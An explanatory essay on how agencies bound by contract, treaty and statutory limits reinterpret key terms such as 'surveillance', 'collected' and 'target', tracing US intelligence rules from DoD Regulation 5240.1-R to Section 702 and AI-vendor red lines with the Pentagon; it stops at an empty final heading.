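# How the party being constrained redefines the key terms in negotiated red lines

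## Who decides what a negotiated limit means

A red line is a use or act that an agreement, law or policy forbids. States accept red lines in arms treaties, legislatures impose them on intelligence services, and AI companies have tried to write them into contracts with the US military. Most consist of a few ordinary words, and someone has to decide what those words cover.

Suppose a company sells an intelligence agency software for searching large files, under a contract that bans its use for "surveillance" of the country's own citizens. The agency later buys a year of phone location records from a data broker, a firm that gathers such records from apps and resells them. The agency's analysts use the software to see where a few thousand citizens slept and whom they met. The company calls this surveillance. The agency's lawyers say surveillance means watching people or intercepting their messages,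 and that the analysts were reading a file the agency owned, containing records the broker had already gathered and would have sold to any buyer.

The agency here is the constrained party, the one whose conduct the red line limits. "Surveillance" is the key term, the word that determines how far the limit reaches. The two sides are fighting over interpretive authority, the power to decide in practice what the term means in a given case. The agency holds most of it, because its lawyers clear the search, its analysts run it, and the company may never hear of it. If the agency's reading stands, the result may be a redefinition, in which the key term takes on a meaning that permits conduct the other side, or an ordinary reader, thought it prohibited.

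The agency's reading is plausible. In *The Situation*, Wittes (2026) discussed a real dispute of this kind, over the AI company Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans. Wittes, who edits the legal site Lawfare and supported the company's lawsuit, pointed out that "mass surveillance" is not a term of art in American surveillance law, and could not tell whether the ban covered only acquiring data or also analyzing data the government already held. Wittes advised Anthropic to limit the ban to acquisition. Under that definition, buying the location file might count as surveillance, but searching it would not.

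### Redefinition and its lookalikes

An agency that ran the search while accepting that the ban covered it would clearly be breaking the agreement. It might hide the search or claim an emergency, but it would agree with the company on what the word meant, so proof of the search would settle the matter. After a redefinition, the constrained party will still maintain that it kept its promise, even when all the facts are public.

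The agency might instead persuade the company to remove the ban. The company would then know that the limit was changing, and could refuse or ask for something in return. Incorporation by reference, which means defining a limit by pointing to another law or policy, makes it harder to separate changing a rule from redefining its terms. If the contract bans surveillance "as defined in agency policy", the agency can change what the ban covers by rewriting the policy, while the contract's text stays the same. In *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, a former CIA lawyer put little faith in departmental regulations because a department can change them "pretty much whenever". OpenAI's 2026 contract with the Pentagon relies partly on such references.

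A numerical limit can be evaded without redefining it. If the contract had banned searches of more than 1,000 people, the agency could have run 999 names at a time. That may defeat the purpose as thoroughly as a redefinition would, but both sides would still agree on what "1,000" means, and the company could ask for a lower number or a rule against splitting searches.

Good-faith interpretation of an unclear text is much harder to tell from redefinition. Every legal text raises some doubt about its scope, as the treaty-law commentary *Article 31* observes, and the agency must form a view of what a rule covers before applying it. A new reading is a redefinition if it displaces an earlier understanding. If neither side thought about purchased records during the talks, and ordinary readers would disagree about whether the ban covers them, the agency has filled a gap, perhaps in its own favour.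 If the company's negotiators said that the ban covered purchased records and the agency's negotiators did not object, the same reading is a redefinition. The sincerity of the agency's lawyers does not settle the question either way, because even if they believe their memo, the company has lost the protection it thought it had.

### How courts read contracts

American courts often look to the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and academics. Open Casebook's *Interpretation* reproduces the Restatement's rules on meaning and the official comments. Under those rules, words with a generally prevailing meaning carry that meaning, and technical terms carry their technical meaning when used in a transaction within their technical field.

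The comments illustrate the tension with a restaurant lease under which the landlord pays for electricity and the tenant pays for "gas or fuel used in the preparation of food". "Fuel" does not ordinarily include electricity. But if the local restaurant trade uses the word to include electricity used for cooking, a court may adopt that meaning, unless another clause shows that the parties did not. Trade usage can also change what a number means. If a contract for horsemeat scraps requires "minimum 50% protein", and both parties know that the trade treats 49.5 per cent as 50, scraps with 49.5 per cent protein meet the requirement.

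An intelligence agency has its trade usages too, and its lawyers can argue that a contract for intelligence work falls within its field. The company can reply that it is a software firm and used the words in their ordinary sense. Under the Restatement, one party's meaning prevails if that party neither knew nor had reason to know that the other meant something different, while the other knew or had reason to know what the first party meant. Otherwise neither meaning binds, and there may be no agreement. The company is therefore well placed if it spelled out its meaning and the agency didn't disclose its own, but not if it knew the agency's private vocabulary and signed anyway.

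A stated definition avoids much of this. Parties can replace a word's normal meaning with their own. Courts give specific and exact terms more weight than general language, and separately negotiated terms more weight than standard ones. A clause providing that "surveillance" includes searches of purchased records would very probably decide the example in the company's favour, although the parties might then dispute whether "purchased" covers records the agency got free from an ally.

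Courts also give great weight to a party's repeated conduct under the contract if the other party knows about it and could object but does not. Under the comments, one party's self-serving conduct carries no weight, so the agency cannot make its reading correct by acting on it repeatedly. This protects the company less than it seems to if the agency runs the software on a classified network. The company's silence then concedes nothing, but the company also has no way to learn of conduct it might object to.

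If two reasonable readings still remain, courts have a tiebreaker called *contra proferentem*. Under section 206 of the American Law Institute's *American Restatement 2nd of the Law of Contracts*, courts generally prefer the meaning that operates "against the party who supplies the words". A legal commentary on LexBlog describes this as a last resort, used only after a plain reading and the outside evidence have both failed to settle the meaning, and notes that it usually favours the contractor in government work because the government usually drafts the contract.

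In US government contracting, the drafter rule has an exception for obvious ambiguities. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Ambiguities* (2013), an entry in its manual for civil litigators, calls an ambiguity latent if the text reasonably, but not obviously, has more than one meaning. The contractor then benefits from the drafter rule, provided that its own reading is reasonable and it relied on that reading. A patent ambiguity is "glaring", obvious enough on the face of the contract to put a reasonable contractor on notice. The contractor must raise a patent ambiguity before bidding if it wants to rely on its own reading later.

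A party that notices a problem with a contract term and doesn't ask about it can lose a later dispute over what the term means. In *Korte Construction Co. v. Secretary of the Army* (Linn, 2026), the Federal Circuit considered a $72.8 million contract for work at Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma. The specification told the builder to extend the "base wide chilled water" piping to the edge of a hangar slab, but the base had no such system. Korte noticed the problem while pricing its bid, assumed it was a drafting mistake and did not ask. When the Army later dropped the pipes and took back $493,639 for them, Korte argued that the contract had never required them. The court held that this reading was unreasonable because it gave an express provision no effect. It added that any remaining ambiguity was patent, and that Korte had known of it and had a duty to inquire.

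The case was about pipes, and the court designated its opinion nonprecedential, so applying it to limits on AI use is an inference. If the reasoning carries over, a vendor that accepts a government-drafted ban on "mass surveillance" after commentators have publicly pointed out that the phrase has no settled legal meaning will struggle to argue that the ambiguity was hidden. If the words come from the vendor's own usage policy, the drafter rule favours the government.

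### Treaties

States settle the meaning of their agreements under Article 31 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. According to Aceris Law, its first paragraph requires interpreters to act in good faith and give terms their "ordinary meaning" in context and in light of the treaty's "object and purpose". The context includes the preamble, annexes and certain agreements that the parties made when they concluded the treaty. Interpreters must also consider the parties' later agreements about meaning, and later practice that establishes their agreement. A term takes a special meaning only if the parties intended one. The United States has never ratified the convention, but Aceris Law notes that Articles 31 to 33 count as customary international law, which binds states even if they have not joined the treaty.

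These rules resemble the contract rules, and they make redefinition no easier. A government that wants an unusual meaning has to show that the parties shared it, and its own practice proves little unless it reflects a common understanding. Treaties differ from contracts more in how they are enforced. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between states only if they have consented to its jurisdiction, and many arms agreements provide for no court. Each government therefore interprets the treaty for itself, and the others can protest, retaliate or accept its interpretation.

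### Agencies and their lawyers

When the constrained party is a government agency, a government lawyer is the first person to interpret the limit, and often the last. US departments have their own general counsels, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel writes the opinions that settle legal questions across the executive branch. President Trump made this hierarchy stricter with Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025). Under section 7, the legal opinions of the President and the Attorney General bind all executive branch employees in their official duties. No employee may present a contrary reading as the position of the United States, even in litigation, without authorisation. The order's stated rationale is that officials who wield executive power should answer to the elected President, and that federal law should be executed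 in a single, coherent way. Courts can still disagree once a case reaches them.

Many cases never do, partly because outsiders do not know how the limit is being interpreted. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the legal scholar Dakota Rudesill defines "secret law" as legal authorities that require compliance but that the government classifies or otherwise withholds. *Secret Law* (Manes, 2018) states that secret rules, directives and legal interpretations have governed the most controversial recent American security programmes, including electronic surveillance, terrorist watch lists and targeted killings.

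A current lawsuit illustrates how hard it can be even to see such an interpretation. In September 2025 the US military began lethal strikes on boats it suspected of carrying drugs, and three days after the first strikes the Office of Legal Counsel issued a memo on the legal authority for them. Civil liberties groups requested the memo under the Freedom of Information Act. ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026) reported that the administration refused, citing national security. In court, the administration also invoked the confidentiality of legal advice and of communications with the President.

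In *ACLU v. U.S. Dep’t of Just*, the trial judge, Paul Engelmayer (2026), rejected part of this defence. Engelmayer found that the government had adopted the memo as "working law", meaning its effective law and policy on the strikes, and that an agency may not use the privileges for internal deliberation and lawyers' advice to keep such law secret. The privilege for presidential communications might still cover the whole memo, unless officials had circulated it beyond the President's close advisers, so Engelmayer ordered the government to give the court alone a list of everyone who had seen it. The government asked him to withdraw the order, arguing that it violated the separation of powers. He refused on 27 October 2026, more than a year after the groups' request, and the memo was still secret. Members of Congress had read it, and some had criticised its reasoning. The lawsuit concerned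 only whether the public could read the memo, so even a complete victory for the groups would leave its interpretation of the law in force.

*On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, written by a former CIA lawyer, lists some of the further obstacles to challenging the interpretation itself: a plaintiff must show a personal injury, the dispute must be ripe, and judges may decline to rule on what they regard as a political question. Plaintiffs who overcome these obstacles may still find that judges defer to the government. Sinnar (2025), in *The Supreme Court & the Unaccountable Racialized Security State*, argues that after a few years of resistance following the September 2001 attacks, the Supreme Court regularly told judges to defer when the government invoked national security, including in surveillance cases.

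### The American surveillance rules

Much of the American material on red lines involves three sources of law and the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Defense Department that intercepts foreign communications. The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), a 1978 statute, regulates surveillance for foreign intelligence and gives a special court a role in supervising it. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, sets general rules for the intelligence agencies and governs much of the collection that FISA does not cover. A President can rewrite the executive order unilaterally, but only Congress can amend FISA.

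The three differ in which people and which data they protect. FISA's "U.S. persons" are chiefly citizens and lawful permanent residents, so the term excludes a foreign student in Chicago, who still has some protection under the Fourth Amendment. FISA also deals mainly with communications, as Wittes notes. If the contract in the opening example had borrowed its definition of surveillance from FISA, the agency's lawyers would have had a good argument that searching a purchased file of location records was not surveillance.

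## When information counts as "collected" in US defence intelligence rules

Executive Order 12333 lets an intelligence agency collect, retain or share information about U.S. persons only under procedures that the agency's head issues and the Attorney General approves. This leaves much of the detail to the constrained party, so the Defense Department could write its own definition of "collected". It did so in *Procedures Governing the Activities of DoD Intelligence Components* (1982), also called DoD Regulation 5240.1-R, which applied to the NSA and the other defence intelligence agencies for almost 34 years.

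Information counted as collected only when "received for use by an employee" of an intelligence agency in the course of official duties. If a source volunteered a letter, it counted as collected when an employee officially accepted it for use. Electronic data also had to be "processed into intelligible form" before it counted as collected.

The definition of "collected" mattered because an agency could collect information identifying a U.S. person only if it needed the information for an assigned function and the information fell into one of thirteen categories, such as foreign intelligence or publicly available material. The agency could then hold the information for up to 90 days while deciding whether the rules allowed it to keep it permanently. The rules also defined "retention" narrowly, to cover only information that staff could retrieve by a person's name or other identifying data.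 Staff with doubts about any of these terms had to ask their agency's own legal office, and questions that office could not resolve went to more senior military lawyers.

### An intercepted email under the 1982 rule

Suppose an engineer in Ohio emailed a colleague in Lyon, and the NSA copied the message from an overseas cable. Under the regulation, the NSA had not yet collected the email, because the copy was still a stream of raw data and no employee had received it for use. The NSA could store the copy in that state without starting the 90-day period, even though most people would say it had already collected the email.

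Next, software reassembles the message and, if necessary, decrypts it. The email is now in intelligible form, but it may be stored in a database that no analyst has searched. The regulation did not specify whether readable text was enough or whether an employee also had to accept it. If an employee had to accept it, the protections for "collected" information began only when an analyst opened the email and decided to use or keep it.

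The Defense Intelligence Agency, which serves the military, taught its staff that collection begins only after information has been gathered. In 2014 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) obtained the agency's intelligence law handbook through a freedom of information lawsuit. According to The Intercept, the section on collecting information about U.S. persons opened with the advice to "adjust your vocabulary", because common definitions could mislead readers. An Army dictionary defined collection simply as gathering information, but under the regulation it was "gathering, plus": an employee also had to take some affirmative step showing an intent to use or retain the information. A footnote added the test of intelligible form, with the caveat that its meaning "may be somewhat problematic". Analysts could hold information for up to six months without having collected it, if they were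 only waiting for a decision on whether they were allowed to collect it.

*When Is Intelligence Considered "Collected"?* (Aftergood, 2006) had publicly pointed out eight years earlier that interception did not count as collection. It quoted John Pike of the research site GlobalSecurity.org, who thought the rule would permit speech recognition software to create records on Americans and search them for patterns that might reveal terrorist sleeper cells. A transcript is surely intelligible, so Pike's reading works only if an employee must also receive the information before it counts as collected. Pike wondered why the NSA had not used this argument instead of the bolder legal claims it was then making for its surveillance. One likely reason is that a departmental regulation cannot override a statute. FISA has its own definition of electronic surveillance, and other parts of the regulation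 restricted particular techniques, so an interception could be unlawful even if it did not count as "collection".

### The case for starting the clock late

Intelligence agencies receive a lot of material that they cannot yet read. Until someone makes a scrambled signal intelligible, an analyst cannot tell whether it mentions a U.S. person, let alone whether it fits one of the thirteen categories. A 90-day limit that started at interception could expire before anyone broke the code. An agency must also decide whether to accept an unsolicited letter, and it would be odd to say that it had collected a letter it was about to send back. On this account, "collected" was an administrative marker for when staff's handling duties and time limits began. A Defense Department news article, republished by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command in 2016, similarly called it "a key term that triggers protections".

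This is a good reason to delay some duties, such as sorting messages by subject, but not all of them. An agency can limit access to an unread archive, or set a date for deleting it, without knowing what the archive contains.

The argument also does not justify using "collected" in its technical sense when speaking to outsiders. If an official tells the engineer in Ohio that the NSA has not collected her emails, she will conclude that the NSA does not have them. Under the 1982 rule, the statement could have been true even if the agency had copies on its servers.

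### Clapper's answer to the Senate

At a hearing on 12 March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden tried to avoid this sort of vocabulary. The NSA's director had denied that the agency held "dossiers" on millions of people, and Wyden said that after a dozen years on the Senate Intelligence Committee he did not really know what a dossier was in this context. He therefore asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. CBS News' *Intel chief apologizes for "erroneous" answer on NSA data* reports that Clapper first said no. When Wyden pressed him, he said "Not wittingly" and added that the agency might collect some inadvertently. Wyden later said that he had sent Clapper's office the question in advance and had given Clapper a chance to amend the answer, according to Vermont Public's *Clapper Apologizes for Answer on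 NSA's Data Collection* (2013).

In June, documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden showed that the agency was gathering the phone records of millions of Americans. Clapper then gave a series of explanations, several of which appear in a Common Dreams (2013) opinion piece. He first said he had meant that the NSA did not "voyeuristically pore through" citizens' emails. He then told Andrea Mitchell of NBC that he had replied in the "least untruthful" manner, and that the difficulty was partly semantic.

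In the same interview, Clapper compared the NSA's stored data to a library. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *DNI James Clapper Interview with Andrea Mitchell* records him saying that staff needed training before they could use the library, and permission, under court supervision, before they could look at an American's book. To him, collecting Americans' data meant "taking the book off the shelf and opening it up and reading it", as quoted in emptywheel's *James Clapper Hails Checks and Balances While Treating Oversight “Too Cute by Half”*. He told Mitchell he had not meant archiving telephone numbers.

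The library comparison resembles the 1982 definition in treating stored, unread data as uncollected, but it fits the phone records badly because a list of numbers, dates and call times is intelligible as soon as it arrives. Clapper also agreed with Mitchell that by "collect" he had meant taking the contents of communications. In that sense, the NSA would never collect a phone record, even when its analysts read it. The regulation's definition did not distinguish contents from other data, and Wyden had asked about data of any type.

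Clapper soon gave up the argument about meaning. In a letter dated 21 June, he told the committee's chair that his answer had been "clearly erroneous". He wrote that he had been thinking about the contents of communications and that the phone records programme had not occurred to him. The Hill's *Intelligence chief Clapper apologizes for ‘erroneous’ statement to Congress* quotes a passage in which he added that his staff had admitted the error to Wyden's staff soon after the hearing, but that he could not correct it publicly while the programme was classified.

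If the letter is accurate, Clapper made a mistake in March and only later cited a special meaning of "collection". His testimony is therefore weak evidence that officials relied on the regulation to mislead Congress. It is better evidence of how little the public could learn from the word, since nobody listening in March could have known which meaning he intended.

### The 2016 manual

The department replaced the regulation in August 2016 with DoD Manual 5240.01. Information now counts as collected when a defence intelligence agency receives it, whether or not the agency keeps it. The Department of Defense's *Fact Sheet* (2016) called this "an important clarification" but also listed it among the major changes. The department's reasons were that protections would now apply from receipt, that agencies would be more accountable for the information they held, and that the new meaning matched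 the one agencies used for federal records generally. The department had evidently come to think that applying the rules from receipt was workable.

It made the trigger workable partly by allowing much more time. An agency may hold intentionally collected information about U.S. persons for up to five years while deciding whether to keep it permanently. The five-year limit also applies to incidentally collected information, meaning information about people who were not the target, if the target was in the United States or the collection involved "special circumstances", such as unusually sensitive data. The limit for incidentally collected information rises to 25 years if the agency reasonably believed that the target was abroad. When the applicable period ends, the agency must delete the information unless it qualifies for permanent retention or senior officials approve an extension.

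The old 90-day period and the new period of up to 25 years start at different points, so comparing their lengths can overstate the loss of privacy. The Department of Defense acknowledged that agencies could previously hold information for more than 90 days before evaluating it for use. The new rules limit how long that earlier stage can last and add controls on who can see and search the data during that time. However, if an analyst would have opened an email in its first week, the old rules required a decision much sooner.

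The manual also says that some information does not count as collected, including information that "only momentarily passes through" an agency's computers. In Defense One's *There's a Big Loophole in the Pentagon's Guide to Eavesdropping*, Robyn Greene of the Open Technology Institute, a digital rights group, argued that this exclusion allowed the NSA to sweep up Americans' communications from internet cables on a very wide scale, so long as it held them only briefly. For example, a system might scan every message on a cable for certain search terms and discard those that did not match. The discarded messages would never count as collected, even though a government computer had examined them.

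A Pentagon spokesman replied that the exclusions did not reduce the protections in the earlier rules. He was probably right, since a message that software scanned and discarded would not have met the 1982 definition either. But Greene's complaint was that the department had kept this part of the old definition. She also noted that the manual did not narrow what Executive Order 12333 authorised the NSA to gather. Changing when information counts as collected affects how an agency must treat it, but may not limit how much the agency can acquire.

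### The NSA's own rules

A classified 1988 annex on signals intelligence, the interception of communications and other electronic signals, stayed in force alongside the new manual, DoDM 5240.01. The NSA released a redacted version of the annex's replacement, the Department of Defense's *Procedures Governing the Conduct of DoD Intelligence Activities* (2021), on 13 January 2021. The new annex's glossary entry for "collection" reads "Defined in DoDM 5240.01", so the Secretary of Defense and the Attorney General can change the annex by amending the manual. The NSA's *Annex A to Policy 12-3* (2022) later reproduced the whole manual as agency policy, replacing general references to defence intelligence agencies with the NSA's name.

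The engineer's email now counts as collected once the NSA receives and stores it. Turning it into readable text is a separate, later stage called processing. The NSA may keep an unevaluated message for five years from collection, and its director can add up to 20 more by certifying to the congressional intelligence committees that national security requires the extension.

The 1982 test still applies to encrypted messages. The NSA may keep an encrypted message long enough to exploit it, and the five-year period begins only when the agency has "processed" it "into intelligible form". If the engineer encrypted her email, the NSA would collect it on the first day but might hold it for many years before the five-year period began.

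The annex also regulates the step that Clapper described as taking a book off the shelf. Analysts need one of several specified grounds to search for an American's communications, such as the person's consent or the Attorney General's approval. The Department of Defense exempted the analysis of metadata, such as email addresses and the times of calls, from these limits. Analysts can therefore chart whom the engineer contacted, regardless of her nationality or location, if they have a documented intelligence purpose.

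In *The NSA's New SIGINT Annex*, Kris found that the annex does not depart radically from the principle that intelligence work must follow the law, but accepted that people could reasonably dispute the balance between privacy and security. Kris once ran the Justice Department's National Security Division and has also served on an NSA advisory panel. Anyone who disputes that balance has little basis for a court challenge, because the annex creates no enforceable rights. Questions about the annex's meaning go to the NSA's own general counsel.

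### Viewing without collecting

Neither definition has changed since. In July 2026, *DoW Issuances*, the official list kept by the Department of War (the Defense Department's new name), still showed the 2016 manual and the 2021 annex with no amendments. Recent guidance has dealt with another of the manual's exclusions, which covers online information that an employee views but does not copy, save, supplement or use.

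The U.S. Army's *Army Dir 2025-15 Use of Publicly Available Information for Intelligence Activities* (2025) calls it "research" when soldiers only look at public information, and "collection" once they copy, save, supplement or use what they find. Research has its own rules, including a list of permitted websites, but the result still nearly reverses Clapper's library analogy. An agency now collects a book when it shelves it unread, while an analyst can read one in someone else's library without collecting it, as long as she doesn't use what she reads.

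That matters for commercial data, because an agency can pay to search a broker's database without ever holding a copy. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *IC Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) therefore regulates "access" as well as collection. The U.S. Space Force's *Headquarters Space Force Guidance Memorandum on Proper Use of Commercially Available Information* (2026) applies the framework to the Space Force's intelligence units. It repeats the 2016 definition of collection and defines access to include viewing data that stays outside the agency's control, or buying a licence to do so. Records that persistently track people's locations within the United States fall into its most sensitive class, and a colonel or civilian equivalent must approve searches of them. An analyst who searched a broker's servers to find out where Americans slept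 might not be collecting anything, but she would still need permission. The Space Force issued the memorandum on 7 May 2026, and it lapses after a year unless a permanent publication replaces it sooner.

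## Who counts as a "target" under Section 702

If the NSA gets the engineer's email from an American internet company instead of an overseas cable, the collection falls under Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, and the key term is "target". Section 702 lets the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence authorise surveillance of foreigners abroad for up to a year at a time, and it requires American phone and internet companies to help. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the programme's rules each year but does not approve individual targets.

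The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Value of U.S. Person Queries* (2026), a fact sheet on the benefits of searching Section 702 data for information about Americans, states that the government "cannot use Section 702 to target U.S. persons". The government can run these searches without "targeting" Americans because the statute uses "target" to describe how the government acquires messages, not what it does with them later.

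### What the statute forbids

The U.S. Code's *Procedures for targeting certain persons outside the United States* lists the limits on Section 702 surveillance. The government may not "intentionally target" anyone it knows to be in the United States, or a U.S. person it reasonably believes to be abroad. It may not target someone abroad if the purpose is to target "a particular, known person" in the United States, a practice called reverse targeting. It may not intentionally acquire a message if it knows at the time that the sender and all the intended recipients are in the United States. It also may not intentionally acquire a message that merely mentions a target. Every acquisition must be consistent with the Fourth Amendment.

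All of these limits except the last depend on the word "intentionally", which is an intent qualifier, a word that restricts a ban to acts done with a certain purpose. It also appears in the AI contracts of 2026. None of the limits forbids the government to obtain an American's messages as such. The NSA can target a foreigner, expecting to receive his correspondence with Americans, without "intentionally targeting" any of them.

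The statute does not define "target", so the agencies' working definition matters. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence acknowledges in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) that the term has "multiple meanings" within the intelligence agencies. For its yearly count, a target is the person, group or foreign power that uses a "selector", such as an email address or phone number, about which the government seeks to collect information. By that measure there were 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 in 2024.

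An advantage of this definition is that auditors can check a list of selectors, and an American's address on the list would be plain evidence of a violation. But auditors cannot tell from the list how many Americans wrote to the people on it, and ODNI's headline figures do not include that number.

### An email from Lyon to Ohio

Suppose the NSA takes an interest in the engineer's colleague in Lyon. An analyst must reasonably believe that the colleague is abroad, establish that he is not a U.S. person, and expect to obtain foreign intelligence from his account. The statute does not require the analyst to suspect him of wrongdoing. The analyst then "tasks" the colleague's email address, adding it to the selectors for which providers must hand over messages. This makes the colleague, but not the engineer, a target.

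He emails the engineer, and his provider gives the NSA a copy. The agency has acquired a message addressed to an American in Ohio, and under the 2016 manual it has also "collected" it. She is still not a target, because the NSA tasked his address, not hers. The ban on domestic messages does not help her either, because he was in France when he wrote. This is called incidental collection because the NSA reached her only through a target, but it is not accidental, since the NSA tasked his address to see whom he wrote to and what he said.

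The message goes into storage, and the FBI, which has access to part of the programme's data, keeps a copy. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the FBI must generally delete unreviewed raw messages within five years after the certification under which it got them expires. Having her correspondence in an FBI database does not make the engineer a target.

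Two years later, an FBI analyst types the engineer's name into that database and reads the results. For this search, called a U.S.-person query, the analyst needs approval from a supervisor or lawyer, must write down the reason, and must expect to find foreign intelligence. In ordinary English, the analyst has now targeted the engineer, because the FBI chose her by name and read her correspondence. Under Section 702 she has still never been a target, since the search acquired nothing new.

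If the analyst wants more of her emails, the FBI cannot task her address under Section 702. It would normally need an individual court order based on probable cause that she is an agent of a foreign power. The government also may not keep her colleague's address on the list in order to read her replies, since that would be reverse targeting. But the colleague probably has some intelligence value of his own, and while he does, a government lawyer can argue that he is the purpose of the surveillance. The lawful and unlawful cases would involve the same selector and messages, and would differ only in the analyst's reasons, which the analyst records.

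Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute that campaigns for tighter surveillance laws, asked Congress in testimony to strengthen the rules against reverse targeting. The current rule covers only a "particular, known" person, so it might not apply if the NSA targeted a foreign firm to learn about the firm's American customers in general.

### Domestic messages and "about" collection

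In 2011 a judge had to decide how far the words "intentionally" and "known" excused the NSA's collection under Section 702. Most Section 702 collection comes from internet service providers. A smaller part, called upstream collection, takes messages from the networks that carry internet traffic. Some of that traffic travels in bundles that contain several messages, according to Lawfare, so the NSA could collect unrelated messages along with one of interest. The NSA was also collecting messages "about" a target, such as an email between two other people that contained the target's address.

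Judge John Bates of the surveillance court ruled on the practice on 3 October 2011. The NSA was then collecting more than 250 million internet communications a year under Section 702, and about 9 per cent of them came from upstream collection. Bates estimated that each year's upstream collection might include as many as 46,000 wholly domestic messages "about" a target, plus 2,000 to 10,000 bundles containing at least one wholly domestic message.

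The government argued that it acquired the domestic messages unintentionally, because its filters had failed to recognise them. Bates rejected this argument because the NSA knew its method would collect thousands of them and used it anyway. However, the statute bans only the acquisition of messages that the government knows at the time to be domestic, and the NSA's equipment could not identify those messages as it collected them. Bates so held that the targeting rules complied with the statute, but observed that the NSA had in practice circumvented the spirit of the ban.

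The NSA had a more independent interpreter for "target" than for "collected", and it still won on this point. Its ignorance helped, because a better filter would have made some of the same collection unlawful. But the agency could not choose to stay ignorant, since the statute requires procedures "reasonably designed" to prevent such acquisitions. However, Bates found that the rules for handling the bundles violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, and he approved a stricter version that November.

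In April 2017 the NSA announced that it would end "about" collection, after admitting to the court that analysts were searching upstream data for Americans in ways prohibited by the rules adopted after the 2011 ruling. Congress initially left the government a way to resume the practice, then removed that option in 2024. The statute now bans intentionally acquiring messages that refer to a target but are not to or from one. This limit is much firmer than the ban on domestic messages, because software can check the addresses to determine whether a target sent or received an email.

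### The argument over later searches

The government's case for incidental collection starts with the fact that a conversation involves at least two people. The NSA cannot know in advance whom a target will contact, and a foreign terrorist's message to someone in Ohio may be the most important one the agency collects. To discard every American's messages automatically, the agency would also have to work out who was American, which could mean investigating people it would otherwise have ignored.

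Under the law, minimisation procedures restrict what information about Americans agencies may keep, use and share after collecting it. When the NSA circulates a report, for example, it normally replaces an American's name with a phrase such as "a U.S. person". Other agencies can ask for the name if they need it. The NSA revealed 24,487 identities on request in 2025, almost double the 2024 figure, according to ODNI, which attributed the rise to a single report on foreign cyberattacks against critical infrastructure.

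The government also points to its compliance record. The U.S. Intelligence Community's fact sheet *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) puts the compliance rate for reviewed FBI searches at 98.9 per cent. The court's 2025 opinion described Justice Department reviews of 19,364 FBI searches in 17 field divisions. Of those searches, 171, or 0.9 per cent, failed the legal standard, though in one division 46 of 396 failed. An earlier round of reviews had found a failure rate of about 4.2 per cent.

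The government's figures on the programme's value are less helpful. The U.S. Intelligence Community says Section 702 supported NSA reporting on every presidential intelligence priority that the agency covered in 2025, and contributed to 90 per cent of CIA-enabled disruptions of synthetic drug trafficking. These are good reasons to keep the programme, but they don't show how much would be lost if agents needed a judge's permission to search its data for information about Americans, which is what most of the critics want.

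Those critics can accept that incidental collection is unavoidable. But they argue that the government didn't need a warrant to read the email of the man in Lyon because he was a foreigner abroad, and that this reason no longer applies when an analyst searches for the engineer. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) calls such queries "backdoor searches" and lists past abuses, including baseless searches for protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The Center wants agents to get a warrant, or the equivalent order from the surveillance court, before they read Americans' messages.

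Defenders reply that the government already holds the messages lawfully, and that police officers don't need a warrant to reread their own files. They add that a search is often most useful early on, before anyone could show probable cause, and that the American being searched for may turn out to be a victim of foreign hackers. The comparison would be stronger if the government had needed a warrant, or some suspicion of the American, to collect the messages.

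The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, moved closer to the critics' position. In July 2014 it found the core of the programme lawful and valuable, but warned that some features, including the unknown scale of incidental collection and the searches for Americans, came close to being unconstitutional. In September 2023 the board still supported renewal, but three of its five members recommended requiring the surveillance court's approval for each search for an American.

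Some judges have also treated the search as a separate event. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) covers one such terrorism case. In 2019, a federal appeals court held that searching stored Section 702 data can raise its own Fourth Amendment question. In a decision released in January 2025, the trial judge ruled that the searches in the case had required a warrant, but let the evidence stand. Under this approach, the fact that nobody targeted the engineer does not settle whether the government may search for her.

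### The 2024 reauthorisation

Congress renewed Section 702 for two years on 20 April 2024, in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. It wrote into law many of the FBI's existing controls, such as prior approval and written reasons for searches about Americans, but did not require warrants. It also required the Justice Department to audit each search about an American within 180 days, and took away most of the FBI's power to run searches solely for evidence of crime. An exception lets the FBI look for material it must preserve or disclose in litigation. ODNI counted 1,081 such searches about U.S. persons in 2025, up from 113 in 2024.

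The same law widened the programme by changing two definitions. One determines which companies must help. An "electronic communication service provider" now includes any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications. On a natural reading, this could cover a business that maintains servers or rents out space for them, even if it never handles anyone's messages. Congress exempted homes, restaurants, community facilities and places such as hotels, which suggests that the definition might otherwise have covered them. Goitein calls the change a "radical expansion" and wants Congress to reverse it.

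The new definition does not expand whom the government can target, but it may increase incidental collection because the government can demand help at more points through which Americans' messages pass. Congress changed the words by a public vote, so this was an amendment rather than a redefinition, however broad the result.

The other change added international drug trafficking to the definition of "foreign intelligence information", and here the government's own reading did matter. In September 2024 the surveillance court approved procedures that used the new definition, but it learned only later how broadly the government interpreted that definition. In its March 2025 opinion the court noted that the criteria for choosing targets were "now known to be broader than had been apparent" from the documents it had approved. It still renewed its approval, because each target also had to fall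 within one of the existing subject areas.

The court was tougher on a new certification on drugs, under which a target needed no connection to a foreign government or its agents. The court thought it "virtually guaranteed" that many of the messages acquired would contain no foreign intelligence, and that some of those would concern U.S. persons. In February 2025 it found parts of the search and minimisation rules deficient. It approved the use of the certification on 9 April.

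### Searches that the FBI did not count

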